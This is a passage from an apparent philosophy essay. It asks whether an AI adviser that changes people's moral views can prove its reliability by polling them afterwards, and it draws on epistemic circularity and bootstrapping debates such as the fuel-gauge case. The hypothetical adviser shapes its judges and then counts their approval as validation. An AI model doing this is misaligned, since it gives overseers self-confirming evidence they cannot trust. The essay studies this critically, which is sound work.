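# Can later endorsement validate a moral change? Epistemic circularity, bootstrapping and AI influence

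## Asking people whether an AI changed their morals for the better

Later endorsement is a person's judgment, after their moral views have changed, that the change was for the better. A father who used to hit his children and now thinks it wrong will usually say, if asked, that he has learned something. People rely on such judgments when they thank a teacher or recommend a book that changed them. How much these judgments prove is open to dispute, because people judge the change using the views it produced.

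AI systems that talk with people about right and wrong make this dispute practical. Such a system can change what its users think, ask them afterwards whether their moral views have improved, and treat a yes as evidence that they have. We will call this procedure the poll. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long been suspicious of arguments that rely on a source to prove that the same source is trustworthy. The poll closely resembles those arguments, but it also closely resembles how most people come to believe, without any AI, that a moral change was progress.

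### One adviser and 100 people

Suppose an AI adviser talks with 100 people who all think grown children owe care to their ageing parents. The adviser argues that nobody owes anything for being born and raised, so looking after a parent is a gift and never a duty, and it persuades all 100. A month later, it asks each of them whether they now see the matter better or worse than before, and all 100 say better.

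The case is invented, and tidier than any real one would be. Nobody resists the adviser, returns to their old view or is indifferent to the change. This is deliberate, because if 100 yeses out of 100 cannot support a conclusion, 70 out of 100 will hardly do so. The direction of the change is arbitrary. The adviser could instead have started with 100 people who thought that children owe their parents nothing and persuaded them that children do have a duty to their parents. Anyone who finds the adviser's view of parents repugnant, or obviously right, can reverse the case.

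From the answers the adviser might draw any of these conclusions:

- The new view is better than the old one.
- The adviser is a reliable moral influence.
- The way in which the adviser changed people's minds was legitimate.

These claims are easy to confuse. The claim that the new view is better is about parents and children, and its truth does not depend on the adviser. The claim about reliability concerns the adviser's general tendency. The philosopher William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, counts a source of belief as reliable if it would yield mostly true beliefs in the sorts of situation in which it normally operates, which is a stronger condition than having been right so far. By that standard, the adviser is reliable if its conversations would generally leave people with better moral views than they had before, and one good result does not establish that. Alston also points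 out that a source can be defined widely or narrowly, and that whether it counts as reliable may depend on the definition. The adviser might be reliable on family duties but unreliable on war. The 100 conversations are therefore weaker evidence of its reliability on moral questions in general than they appear, since they involve 100 people but only one moral question.

Legitimacy depends on method. An adviser has a fair claim to it if it gives its reasons, answers objections truthfully and leaves people free to disagree, but not if it makes up statistics, flatters people or repeats itself until they give in. Either method could lead to a true view or a false one, since a liar may argue for the right side and an honest, patient arguer may be wrong about what children owe. So a person could accept any one of the adviser's three conclusions and reject the other two. The adviser asked the 100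 people whether they see the matter better now, and their answers bear directly only on the new view. It needs further premises to conclude that it is reliable or that its methods are decent.

### Holding a view and endorsing the change

When the conversations end, each of the 100 people holds the new view. To endorse the change, a person must also compare how they think now with how they thought before, and prefer how they think now. Someone can hold the new view without endorsing the change. For example, a daughter may be unable to fault the argument that she owes her father nothing, but wish she had never heard it because she thinks it has made her colder. Or she may suspect that she gave in because it was late and she was tired.

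The gap is narrow, though. Anyone who believes that grown children owe their parents no care must, to be consistent, also think their earlier belief in the duty was false. If "better" means only "closer to the truth", a yes follows from the new belief, and the answers a month later show little except that the 100 people still hold the view they had when the conversation ended. A yes is more informative if "better" means more than that. A respondent might mean that she now understands considerations she used to overlook, or that she would have the same conversation again knowing exactly how it influenced her. Like most one-line survey questions, the adviser's question allows all of these readings.

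### Two kinds of circle

An argument for a source's reliability is epistemically circular when someone accepts its premises on the basis of that same source. This definition follows the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, which credits Alston with first using the term in this sense. Alston's example is sight. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and I look to see whether you are right, I am using sense perception to check sense perception. A camera would not help, because somebody has to look at the photograph, or at whatever instrument reads it.

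Suppose I do this many times. I list a large sample of perceptual beliefs, note whether each was true, find that 97% were, and conclude that sense perception is reliable. The form of this argument is fine. The conclusion is not among the premises, which are all about things like goldfinches. The argument therefore avoids what Alston calls logical circularity, where the conclusion is itself one of the premises. "I am a good moral guide, therefore I am a good moral guide" is logically circular. It is valid but useless, since anyone entitled to the premise already has the conclusion.

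The goldfinch argument is circular because of how I came by its premises. If someone keeps asking why I should believe those premises, I will eventually have to say that my eyes are generally reliable. Alston adds that this is due to our situation as human beings, not to the logic or meaning of the sentences. A creature that detected goldfinches in some other way could use the same premises to reach the same conclusion without circularity. So to tell whether an argument is epistemically circular, we have to know where the arguer got the premises.

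With the adviser's reasoning written out in steps, it is possible to see where a circle might enter:

1. After talking with the adviser, 100 people moved from the old view to the new one.
2. All 100 say that the new view is better.
3. So the new view is better.
4. So the adviser improved the moral views of 100 people.
5. So the adviser is a reliable moral influence.

Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary observation, which the adviser can do as well as anyone. Any problem starts at step 3, which assumes that the respondents' judgment about parents and children is correct. The adviser partly shaped that judgment. If the 100 respondents are only repeating the adviser's opinion, the argument fits the definition of epistemic circularity. It doesn't fit, or fits much less well, if they formed their own opinions after hearing a case and thinking about it at home for a month. The five steps don't establish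 which is the case.

### Asking a man whether he is honest

The best-known illustration of what is wrong with such circles comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. In the *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Reid lists among the first principles of human knowledge that our natural faculties for telling truth from error do not deceive us, and says that nobody could prove this to someone who demanded proof. He says that using reason to prove that reason is trustworthy is as absurd as "trying to settle whether a man is honest or not by asking him" (in Jonathan Bennett's modernised wording at Early Modern Texts).

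Reid does not explain why asking the man is absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its paraphrase that he would of course say he was honest whether or not he was. His answer therefore teaches the questioner nothing. This complaint is slightly different from circularity, where the problem is that the questioner has to trust the man in order to learn that he is trustworthy.

Probability theory has an exact measure for this second complaint. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence E for a claim H is the probability of E if H is true, divided by the probability of E if H is false:

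LR = P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and does neither if the ratio is exactly 1.

If honest men and liars are equally certain to say "I am honest", the ratio for Reid's man is 1. For the poll, E is the 100 yeses and H might be the claim that the new view is better. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of 100 yeses is 0.9 if the change was for the better and 0.3 if it was not. The ratio is then 3, so the poll is some evidence for H. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, the ratio is 1 and even a unanimous poll is no evidence for H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that only the ratio between the two probabilities matters, not their absolute size.

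The lower figure is the hard one to obtain. A puzzle in Barnett's (2013) *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* shows why, though Barnett uses it for another purpose. A traveller named Raymond lands on an island of knights, who answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves, who answer every one incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" A knight says yes, and so does a knave, because the correct answer is no. A fool says yes half the time. So a yes is no evidence for knight over knave (the ratio is 1), but it favours knight over fool by 2 to 1. The ratio for "knight" against "not a knight" depends on the mix of knaves and fools. If they are equally common, a stranger who is not a knight says yes three times in four, and the ratio is 4/3.

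The hypothesis "the change was not for the better" also combines several possibilities. The adviser may have argued honestly but been wrong, charmed people into agreement, or altered what they count as a good reason along with their view of parents. A unanimous yes a month later may be much more probable in one of these cases than in another, so the poll has no definite likelihood ratio until someone specifies how likely each case is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some statisticians refuse on principle to calculate with such bundled hypotheses because the result depends on how one weights the parts.

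Barnett calls Raymond's procedure self-verification and distinguishes it from bootstrapping, in which someone builds up a record of a source's successes by checking its outputs only against themselves. For example, a driver might decide that her fuel gauge is accurate because it has always matched the level in the tank, when she knows that level only from the gauge. The poll fits neither description exactly. The adviser asks for a verdict, as Raymond does, and collects verdicts into a record, as the driver does, but it asks other people rather than itself.

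### Fallacy, or the ordinary way of confirming progress

There are two opposed views of what the poll is worth. One is that the poll is a fallacy, because the adviser changed the judges and then asked for their judgment. This repeats the mistake of Reid's questioner, with 100 people instead of one. Some philosophers reject circular arguments in general. Richard Fumerton, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls using perception to justify perception "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity", and *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* argues at length against the legitimacy of epistemically circular arguments. Barnett also rejects them but locates the fault earlier. On his account, with some qualifications, asking a doubtful source about itself is no worse than asking it about anything else. The mistake is to take its word on any subject before having reason to think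 it reliable. If the 100 people believed what the adviser told them about parents simply because it told them, the error would then lie in the original conversations rather than in the poll.

According to the other answer, people confirm every moral advance by the same method as the poll. Those who think the abolition of slavery was progress judge it by moral views that abolition helped to form. They can't step outside their moral views to judge it, just as the sailors in Otto Neurath's image must rebuild their ship at sea, without a dry dock. If the adviser's 100 yeses are worthless because the change shaped the people who gave them, the same objection seems to apply to everyone who is glad that their society gave up slavery.

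Epistemology has its own version of this defence. Alston thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all "basic" sources, meaning that any otherwise good argument for their reliability has to use premises from the source in question. He also argued that this need not ruin the argument. If I can be justified in believing that there is a goldfinch outside without first being justified in believing that my eyes are reliable, then I can use beliefs like that one as premises in an argument that they are. The argument won't persuade someone who really doubts perception, because they will reject the premises too. Reid himself, a few lines after the remark about the honest man, says that we must trust our faculties about their own truthfulness, since we have no others to judge them by. Alston (1985), in *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, observes that the circular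 argument still has some content, because memory might have turned up evidence that memory is unreliable. The fact that it has not done so is some evidence of its reliability, though not proof.

*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* tries to sort better circular arguments from worse ones, rather than condemning or excusing them all. On its account, using a crystal ball to confirm the crystal ball is foolish, and believing that a witness is reliable solely because he says so is dogmatic, but using a witness's testimony critically to gauge his reliability can be benign if there is plenty of it. Even defenders of circular arguments seem to need some distinction of this kind. Alston himself conceded in later work that the defence of perception also covers crystal-ball gazing, because if the ball is reliable, its record can show that it is.

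The poll's value as evidence depends a good deal on whether the reliability in question is that of moral judgment as a whole or only that of the adviser. Moral judgment as a whole may well be a basic source in Alston's sense, since nobody has ever checked a moral view without using some other moral view. The adviser is only one influence on that judgment, and people had opinions about what they owe their parents before it spoke to them. Those who call the poll a fallacy think it relies on the adviser's own influence to show that the adviser is reliable, while those who defend it think the 100 people are simply using their moral judgment, as anyone would have to.

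## How a source seems to prove its own reliability

Roxanne is the driver who decides that her fuel gauge is accurate because it has always matched the tank. Jonathan Vogel invented her in 2000 as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Philosophers have argued about the example since.

Roxanne's gauge works. She has never looked into whether it does, though, and she has no reason to think it reliable or unreliable. Nor does she have any other way of telling how much fuel she has, since she can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. Each day she reads the gauge and reasons:

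1. Today the gauge reads "full".
2. Today the tank is full.
3. So today the reading matches what is in the tank.

On other days the gauge reads "half" or "a quarter", and line 2 changes with it. Line 3 is always the same. After a few months she continues:

4. The reading has matched the tank every time I have looked.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Most people who meet this argument think Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. It is much harder to say which line is at fault, and reliabilism seems to allow them all. Briesen goes through the steps in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*. Roxanne believes line 1 because she looked, and her eyesight is good. She believes line 2 because she trusts the gauge, and since the gauge works, trusting it is a reliable way to form beliefs about fuel. She doesn't know that it works, but on a reliabilist theory the process has to be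 reliable and the believer need not have any opinion about it. Line 3 follows logically from lines 1 and 2, line 4 adds up the days, and line 5 is an ordinary induction from a long record.

Reliabilists usually add that a belief loses its justification if the believer has a reason to distrust its source. A driver whose mechanic had told her the gauge was faulty would not be justified in believing line 2. But Roxanne has heard no such warning, and Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me* that treating a mere lack of evidence for the gauge as evidence against it would go against the spirit of reliabilism.

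So if reliabilism is true, Roxanne can become justified in believing that her gauge is reliable by looking at it from the driver's seat. Stewart Cohen named this the problem of easy knowledge, and argued that it affects every theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable.

### One glance, and a red table

The argument can be made without the induction in line 5, which is an obvious place to look for a flaw. Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne somehow knows in advance that her gauge is either reliable or "anti-reliable", meaning that its reading never matches the tank. She then needs only one glance to conclude that it is reliable. The gauge reads "full", so the tank is full and the reading matches on this occasion. The gauge therefore isn't anti-reliable, so it is reliable. Apart from her right to trust the gauge and her own eyes, the argument needs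 only closure, the principle that someone who is justified in believing some premises is also justified in believing whatever they jointly entail.

Cohen's own example has no gauge in it at all. Somebody looks at a table and reasons roughly as follows, to paraphrase the version that Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, quotes from him:

1. This table looks red.
2. So it is red.
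3. A red table can't be a white one lit by red lamps.
4. So this isn't a white table lit by red lamps.

A white table under red lights would have looked the same, yet the person has apparently ruled out misleading lighting without checking the lights. Unlike Roxanne, she has no record of successes, and her conclusion concerns only one way her eyes might have misled her on one occasion. In both cases, someone deduces from a source's output that the source did not go wrong.

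Peter Klein objected that line 4 isn't really about anyone's eyes, because any red table satisfies it, whatever the lighting, and so does any green one. Melchior grants that Klein may be right about line 4, but avoids the objection by keeping line 1 in the conclusion. "The table looks red" and "the table is red" together entail that the table looks red and is as it looks, which is a claim about whether her eyes were accurate.

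According to Melchior, these cases leave three unattractive options. The first is to accept easy knowledge, which means the person knows, just from the look of the table, that the lighting is not deceiving her. The second is to give up closure by saying that she knows the table is red, and knows that a red table isn't a white one under red lights, but doesn't know that this table isn't a white one under red lights. The third is to deny that she knows the table is red until she has established that her eyes are reliable. She will then need another source to establish that, and a reason to trust that source, and so on, with the result that she knows nothing.

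The last option is easy to accept for a fuel gauge. A driver who refuses to believe an untested gauge is being careful, and she can always go and test it. But nobody can test their eyes without looking at something. Much of the disagreement about Roxanne comes from this difference, because a diagnosis that is sensible for gauges may leave us with no grounds for trusting perception.

### A broken gauge would have passed

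Suppose Roxanne's gauge had been stuck at "half". She would have read "half" each morning, believed the tank was half full, and counted another match. After a few months she would have concluded that the gauge was reliable.

Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick built this complaint into their accounts of knowledge. They held that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false, a condition called sensitivity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Cohen's argument that beliefs about the reliability of our own sources fail this condition, and that failure seems to be what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning. In the red table case, if the table were another colour, it would look different in an ordinary room, so the person's belief that it is red is sensitive. Her belief that it isn't a white table under red lights is insensitive, because if it were one, she would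 still believe that it wasn't. On this account, she knows that the table is red without knowing that it isn't a white table under red lights, so closure fails.

Many philosophers will not accept that consequence, and the appeal to sensitivity also faces a separate difficulty. Ten minutes ago I left some butter in a hot pan, and I am now in the next room. I know that the butter has melted. If it had somehow stayed solid, I would still believe that it had melted, because I can't see the pan from here. Much inductive knowledge is like this, as Vogel pointed out in the 1980s. If insensitive beliefs can be knowledge, the insensitivity of Roxanne's belief doesn't yet explain why it isn't knowledge.

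The verdict also depends on how the source would have failed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman suggested that the relevant alternative to reliable eyesight might be eyesight that goes wrong at random. People with such eyesight would see many contradictions and soon stop trusting their eyes, so the belief that our eyes are reliable might be sensitive after all. If the nearest alternative is eyesight that goes wrong in a regular way, people would not notice the errors.

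Kitchen scales show the difference. A cook can weigh two bags of rice separately, add the results, and then weigh the bags together. If the scales read 1 kg, 2 kg and then 3.6 kg, she has learned from the scales alone that something is wrong with them. Scales that gave random weights would almost certainly fail this test, but scales that always read a tenth too heavy would pass it, giving 1.1, 2.2 and 3.3 kg. So using a source to check itself can reveal some kinds of error, though not all, whereas Roxanne's method would reveal none.

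In *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*, Melchior (2020) proposes that a method must be sensitive to count as a way of checking something, but perhaps not to count as a way of knowing it. That seems about right for Roxanne. I wasn't checking the butter, but Roxanne thought she was checking the gauge when she wasn't.

### An investigation that cannot lose

Titelbaum starts from the principle that an investigation can't support a conclusion it could not have undermined, an idea he traces through Nozick and Karl Popper back to Francis Bacon. He applies the principle to what the investigator knows beforehand, so nobody has to decide which kind of broken gauge is relevant.

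Suppose Roxanne is an epistemologist who knows in advance that she will read the gauge every day for three months. She doesn't know what the readings will be, but she knows that she will count each of them as a match. In Titelbaum's version, Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds fuel each day before she looks, so that the pattern of readings can't reveal that the gauge is faulty. Otherwise, a needle that climbed from a quarter to full overnight might make her suspicious. If reliabilism is true and Roxanne knows it, she can say in advance that the three months of readings will justify her in believing that the gauge is reliable, provided that it is. She can also say that they won't give her any reason to think the gauge unreliable, even if it is.

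Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation and gives exact conditions for it. Let *p* be the claim under investigation, *t1* a time before the investigation and *t2* a particular time after it. J stands for "the investigator is justified in believing that" and K for "the investigator knows that", with a number for the time. An investigation is no-lose if all three of these hold:

- ¬J₁p: at *t1* she is not justified in believing *p*.
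- K₁(¬J₂¬p): at *t1* she knows that she will not be justified at *t2* in believing that *p* is false.
- K₁(p → J₂p): at *t1* she knows that if *p* is true, she will be justified at *t2* in believing it.

She starts without justification for *p*, may end up with it, and knows that she has nothing to lose. Titelbaum claims that no correct theory of justification allows such an investigation, except in a few odd cases, mostly ones where the investigator forgets something.

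Vogel had considered a similar complaint about Roxanne and set it aside, because the process by which I know that I am conscious can't produce any other result either, and there is nothing wrong with it. Titelbaum replies that the consciousness case fails his first condition, since there is never a time when I can investigate whether I am conscious and lack justification for believing that I am. He also requires a particular *t2*, which keeps some legitimate searches from counting as no-lose. Somebody who checks the whole numbers one at a time for a certain property may find a number that has it, but can never show that there are none. Her search isn't no-lose, because she can't name a date by which she would have found the number if it existed.

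Titelbaum tells a story about a jester to show how bad a no-lose investigation would be. The King of England has heard a rumour that Giacomo, who has come from Italy, is a great seducer. The rumour comes from an unreliable source, so the King isn't justified in believing it. He orders Giacomo to entertain the court with stories of his conquests. If Giacomo is a seducer, he must tell true stories, and if he isn't, he must make up convincing ones. The penalty for disobedience is death, and Italian nobles nearby know the truth and would gladly expose him. Giacomo is in fact a seducer, and he tells the court true stories about the women whose hearts he has broken.

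The King has surely not found out that the rumour is right, since he would have heard much the same stories from a jester who had never kissed anyone. Yet if he is justified in believing each story, then by closure he is justified in believing that Giacomo is a seducer. Titelbaum adds a version in which the King is called away and afterwards asks a trustworthy earl whether the jester told plenty of such tales. The King could have predicted the earl's "yes" before the evening began, so it would be very strange if hearing it gave him more reason to believe the rumour.

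I think the jester is hard to answer, but the argument is about theories of justification more than about Roxanne. If the King's evening could not have justified him in believing anything, he does not meet the third condition, so he has not conducted a no-lose investigation. Titelbaum shows that a theory that permits Roxanne's reasoning would also have to permit that of a better-informed Roxanne who knows beforehand that she can't lose. He says this may not be all that is wrong with bootstrapping.

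It also leaves open what to believe instead. Titelbaum lists four ways a theory can avoid the problem. It can deny that anyone is ever justified in believing anything, or it can deny closure. It can hold, as Crispin Wright does, that people are entitled to trust certain basic sources, such as perception, without having earned that entitlement, in which case they never meet the first condition. Or it can accept that whenever people lack justification for a belief, they are in a position to tell that they lack it.

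The last of these works indirectly. Suppose Roxanne finishes her three months without justification for *p*, and can tell. She knew that she would end up with justification if *p* were true, so she can now conclude that *p* is false, which the second condition rules out. So she is bound to end up justified in believing *p*, and she could have worked that out at the start. Forgetfulness aside, someone who is justified in believing that she will be justified in believing *p* is already justified in believing it. Roxanne would then have been justified from the start, which breaks the first condition. A reliabilist can't easily accept this principle linking future to present justification, because a person may have no way to tell whether the process she uses is reliable.

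### Feeding the results back in

Reliabilists can reply, without giving up their theory, that Roxanne's procedure as a whole is unreliable. If she applied it to a hundred gauges, good and bad, she would conclude that all hundred were reliable. So by their own standard, the procedure does not justify any of those conclusions.

Vogel asked where the unreliability came from, given that every step is reliable. Jonathan Weisberg answered that it came from the induction. He proposed a restriction on inductive reasoning called No Feedback. Roughly, if someone draws intermediate conclusions from her data, she can't use them to reach a further conclusion by induction unless the data would have made that conclusion probable enough without them. Roxanne's data are the readings (full, half, half, a quarter), which on their own give her no reason to think that the gauge is reliable. She infers from them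 how much fuel there was, and then uses those inferred amounts alongside the readings, as though they were a second set of observations that agreed with the first.

This describes well what Roxanne does, but it has two weaknesses as an explanation. Titelbaum's one-glance version contains no induction, so a restriction on induction doesn't block it, and if Weisberg blocks the deduction as well, he has to give up closure. The restriction may also be too strict. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) call Weisberg's blanket rejection of this kind of reasoning "both unwarranted and unwelcome". Drawing on an older discussion in the philosophy of science, they argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to handle Roxanne's case.

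Philosophers of science have reason to worry about Weisberg's rule, because scientists constantly use a theory to work out quantities from their instruments, and then use those quantities as evidence for something else, sometimes for the theory itself. The rule allows the cook's reasoning about her scales, because her three readings fail to add up before she has concluded anything about rice, but it may not allow less tidy cases. Melchior groups Douven and Kelp with Titelbaum, as people who think the trouble with bootstrapping is that it can deliver only one result. If they are right, feeding results back is a problem only when the procedure could not have counted against the source.

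Vogel had two further objections to calling the whole procedure unreliable, and Briesen tries to answer both. The first is that any piece of reasoning belongs to many types, some reliable and some not. A woman who recognises a maple through her office window is using good eyesight to identify a familiar tree, but she is also identifying a tree through a solid obstruction, which sounds like a poor method. It is therefore unclear why Roxanne's reasoning should be classed as "bootstrapping" rather than as some more respectable type. Briesen replies that reliabilists need a general way of picking the right type anyway, and that any acceptable one will have to count the woman's belief as justified and Roxanne's as unjustified.

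The other objection is that reliabilists themselves need circular arguments to answer the sceptic. Briesen thinks they need these arguments only to show that we are justified in believing that our beliefs are justified. To defend the ordinary beliefs, they can deny that justification always requires evidence.

This may well save reliabilism from refutation. But it does little to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning, because Briesen uses the judgment that her belief is unjustified to decide which type of process she was using.

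### Believing the gauge in the first place

Barnett holds that the usual mistake is to rely on a doubtful source about anything at all, and so would object to Roxanne's reasoning at line 2. She has no reason to think that the gauge is reliable, so she is not justified in believing that the tank is full.

Barnett argues that after line 2 it is too late to object. Suppose the gauge has five possible readings and Roxanne looks at it on ten days. If it pointed at random, it would match the tank one time in five, and on all ten days about once in ten million (1 in 5¹⁰). So if she is entitled to believe that it was right on each of those days, she has overwhelming evidence that it isn't pointing at random. She can't sensibly accept the ten matches and still wonder about the gauge. She also can't object that ten small risks of error add up to a large one, because a gauge that is right 99.9% of the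 time has about a 99% chance of being right ten times in a row. Either her conclusion about the gauge is justified or her beliefs about the fuel never were, and Barnett chooses the second.

Ten actual matches would favour a perfect gauge over a random one by a likelihood ratio of nearly ten million to one. But Roxanne has observed only ten readings, and she recorded each as a match, as she would have with any gauge, so the likelihood ratio for her evidence is 1. In line 2 she moves from evidence that favours neither gauge to a belief that, if she were entitled to it, would strongly favour the perfect one.

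But Barnett's principle, as first stated, does not cover every case. In his example, Charles knows that his barometer is reliable, but not whether it is right 95% of the time or always, and he thinks the two equally likely. The barometer reads "low", and Charles becomes certain that the pressure is low. After doing this for a hundred days, he counts a hundred correct readings and concludes that the barometer is perfect. He is bootstrapping just as Roxanne was, although he had every reason to think his source reliable.

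Barnett therefore replaces the principle with one about degrees of confidence. In straightforward cases, people should be as confident in what a source indicates as they expect the source to be accurate:

expected reliability = the sum, over each possible level of reliability, of (probability of that level × that level)

For Charles this is (½ × 100%) + (½ × 95%), or 97.5%. If he is only 97.5% confident in each reading, he learns nothing about the barometer's reliability from his hundred days of readings. He should still be 50% confident that it is perfect, and only a little over 50% confident that it has been right all hundred times, since a 95% reliable barometer would almost certainly have made at least one error. He went wrong by rounding 97.5% up to certainty for each reading, and over a hundred readings these small errors added up to a large one.

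I find this the most convincing account of gauges and barometers. It explains why extra readings don't help, covers the one-glance version, and doesn't require anyone to give up closure or induction. But it has difficulty with perception. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, begins from the natural thought that nobody can have justified perceptual beliefs without a prior justified belief that perception is reliable. He describes a familiar argument that this makes justified perceptual belief impossible, since the prior belief would seem to have to come from perception itself. Barnett mentions several possible answers, including that people may be justified by default in trusting their own faculties, though not in trusting a gauge. His account of Roxanne can stand if some such answer works, but otherwise it leads to the scepticism that Melchior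 warned of.

### Nobody to persuade

As Melchior summarises their position, Peter Markie and James Pryor think that philosophers have misunderstood what bothers them about these arguments. Markie thinks bootstrapping looks defective because it begs the question in an argument with somebody else, but that it is a perfectly good way to acquire knowledge. Pryor takes a similar view of arguments that start from what we see around us and conclude that our senses are not deceiving us. He calls them "persuasively crippled" but thinks their premises do support their conclusions. On this view, the only thing wrong with the gauge argument is that it can't persuade anyone who doubts the gauge, because that person will also doubt line 2.

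This is true of people who doubt the gauge, but neither Roxanne nor anyone else in the story doubts it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she simply doesn't know whether it is reliable. Even with no doubter to persuade, it still seems that she can't find out about the gauge in this way. This is also a problem for Michael Bergmann's proposal that such circles are benign as long as nobody questions the source or ought to.

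Markie's defenders might answer that Roxanne doubts the gauge's reliability after all. Melchior counts someone as doubting a claim if she either rejects it or suspends judgment about it, and Roxanne is suspending judgment once she has asked herself whether the gauge is reliable and found no answer. People who suspend judgment about a source's reliability normally suspend judgment about its readings too. So she would not believe line 2, and the argument would not persuade even her. Cohen made much the same reply to Markie, that bootstrapping is no more persuasive to the person doing it than to an opponent.

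But Melchior describes what people usually come to believe, while the dispute is about what they are justified in believing. If we add that Roxanne would be right to suspend judgment about the fuel, Melchior's explanation is no longer about persuasion and becomes the same as Barnett's.

One case suits Markie and Pryor better. Children form beliefs about the things around them in their first year, but according to the psychological research that Melchior cites, they can't think of their senses as sources that might be right or wrong until they are about four. By then they have thousands of beliefs that came from their senses, and they rely on those beliefs to conclude that their senses work. This is bootstrapping on a large scale, yet hardly anyone finds it unpersuasive. Melchior explains this by saying that when the evidence came in, the child had no opinion about the source and hadn't even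 suspended judgment about it. Melchior knows of no study that tests this directly. Even if the explanation is correct, it accounts only for why people don't object to the child's reasoning, and the child may still be no better justified than Roxanne.

### What a dipstick would add

Suppose Roxanne stops relying on the gauge and checks the fuel with a dipstick. Every diagnosis above would count this as progress. If the gauge were stuck at "half", a dipstick in a full tank would show it, and Roxanne can't rule out beforehand that the dipstick will contradict the gauge. Her beliefs about the fuel no longer come from the gauge, so she isn't feeding its readings back in or trusting it before she has a reason to. Even someone who had doubted the gauge all along could accept the result. Markie and Pryor don't think she needs the dipstick to know, but they would agree that it can persuade a doubter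 when another month of readings can't.

People usually explain this by saying the dipstick is an independent check. Titelbaum rightly complains that they seldom say what "independent" means. He suggests it may partly mean that the investigator could notice if the check went badly. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* proposes a related repair to reliabilism, on which a method gives justified beliefs only if the person has appropriately tested it by her other methods.

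This raises the question of what counts as a different method. Melchior points out that one could treat the same gauge at two times as two sources. If any second source were enough, Roxanne could use each to confirm the other's reliability, and she would still be relying on the gauge alone to show that it is reliable.

Checking the gauge against a physically separate instrument may be no better. Suppose the gauge always reads a quarter of a tank too high, and the previous owner made the dipstick by dipping a bare stick in the tank and marking it with whatever the gauge read. If Roxanne compares the two every morning for a year, they will agree every time, and both will be wrong. She has to find out how the dipstick was marked before she can treat the agreement as evidence.

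## Whether the poll repeats the fuel gauge mistake

The adviser's 100 respondents may resemble the dipstick that the previous owner marked by copying the gauge. The adviser talked to all of them before the poll and may have shaped the judgment they use to answer its question. Comparing its view of parents with theirs may therefore not be an independent check.

### The two arguments side by side

| Step | Roxanne | The adviser |
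|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gauge reads "full". | The adviser told this person that grown children owe their parents no care. |
| 2 | The tank is full. | Grown children owe their parents no care. |
| 3 | So the reading matches the tank. | So what the adviser told this person was true. |
| 4 | It has matched every day. | The same goes for all 100 people. |
| 5 | So the gauge is reliable. | So the adviser is a reliable moral influence. |

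Step 4 differs slightly between the two cases. Roxanne's record covers many days with different amounts of fuel, but the adviser's covers a single moral claim, so if step 2 is false for one person, it is false for all 100. The larger difference is why each accepts step 2. Roxanne relies on her gauge. An adviser could similarly assume that its own opinion about parents is true, note that 100 people now share it, and count 100 improvements. That would be plain bootstrapping, with no need for a poll. The adviser that runs a poll accepts step 2 because 100 people tell it so.

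The people polled have several things that a fuel gauge lacks. Each has opinions about promises, gratitude and family that the adviser didn't influence. A respondent may remember both her old and new views of what she owes her father, and in the month since the conversation she may have stopped phoning him and seen what happened. She can also answer "worse", while a fuel gauge has no reading that means it has deteriorated.

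So the adviser's argument, written down, looks better than Roxanne's because none of its premises is the adviser's own opinion. But once Roxanne has the copied dipstick, she too can compare its reading with the gauge's without assuming that the gauge is right. Her result still depends on the gauge, because somebody used the gauge to mark the stick years earlier. Nobody can find that dependence by inspecting the premises, since it is in the stick's history.

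Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, describes the same arrangement in AI systems that guess at people's mental states. A system infers from someone's language that she is anxious and changes its questions and advice accordingly. Later, she describes herself in ways that fit the inference better. The system may have been right from the start, but it may also have made her anxious or taught her to describe herself that way. Kim calls this "post-deployment criterion endogeneity", because the system's output has helped cause the evidence used to check it. Kim still counts a changed person as evidence, but as "causally situated evidence". The essay is about feelings and reports no experiment with human subjects, but its causal point applies equally to moral views.

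The dependence is worse in some cases than in others. If the previous owner had copied only the top mark from the gauge and measured out the others with a jug, the dipstick would still reveal many of the gauge's errors. One conversation about parents probably leaves most of a person's moral judgment unchanged, while a year of daily conversations about everything might change much more of it.

### Could the adviser have lost?

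Titelbaum's conditions for a no-lose investigation give a stricter test. Let *p* be the claim that the change was for the better. The poll meets the conditions if the adviser has no justification for *p* at the start, knows that the poll won't count against *p*, and knows that it will justify *p* if *p* is true.

An adviser might avoid the fuel gauge mistake because it had arguments about parents before it talked to anyone. If they were good enough, it was already justified and didn't need a poll. But the poll matters most to people who can't settle the question from the arguments, such as a company deciding whether to keep the adviser running, so suppose the arguments leave the question open.

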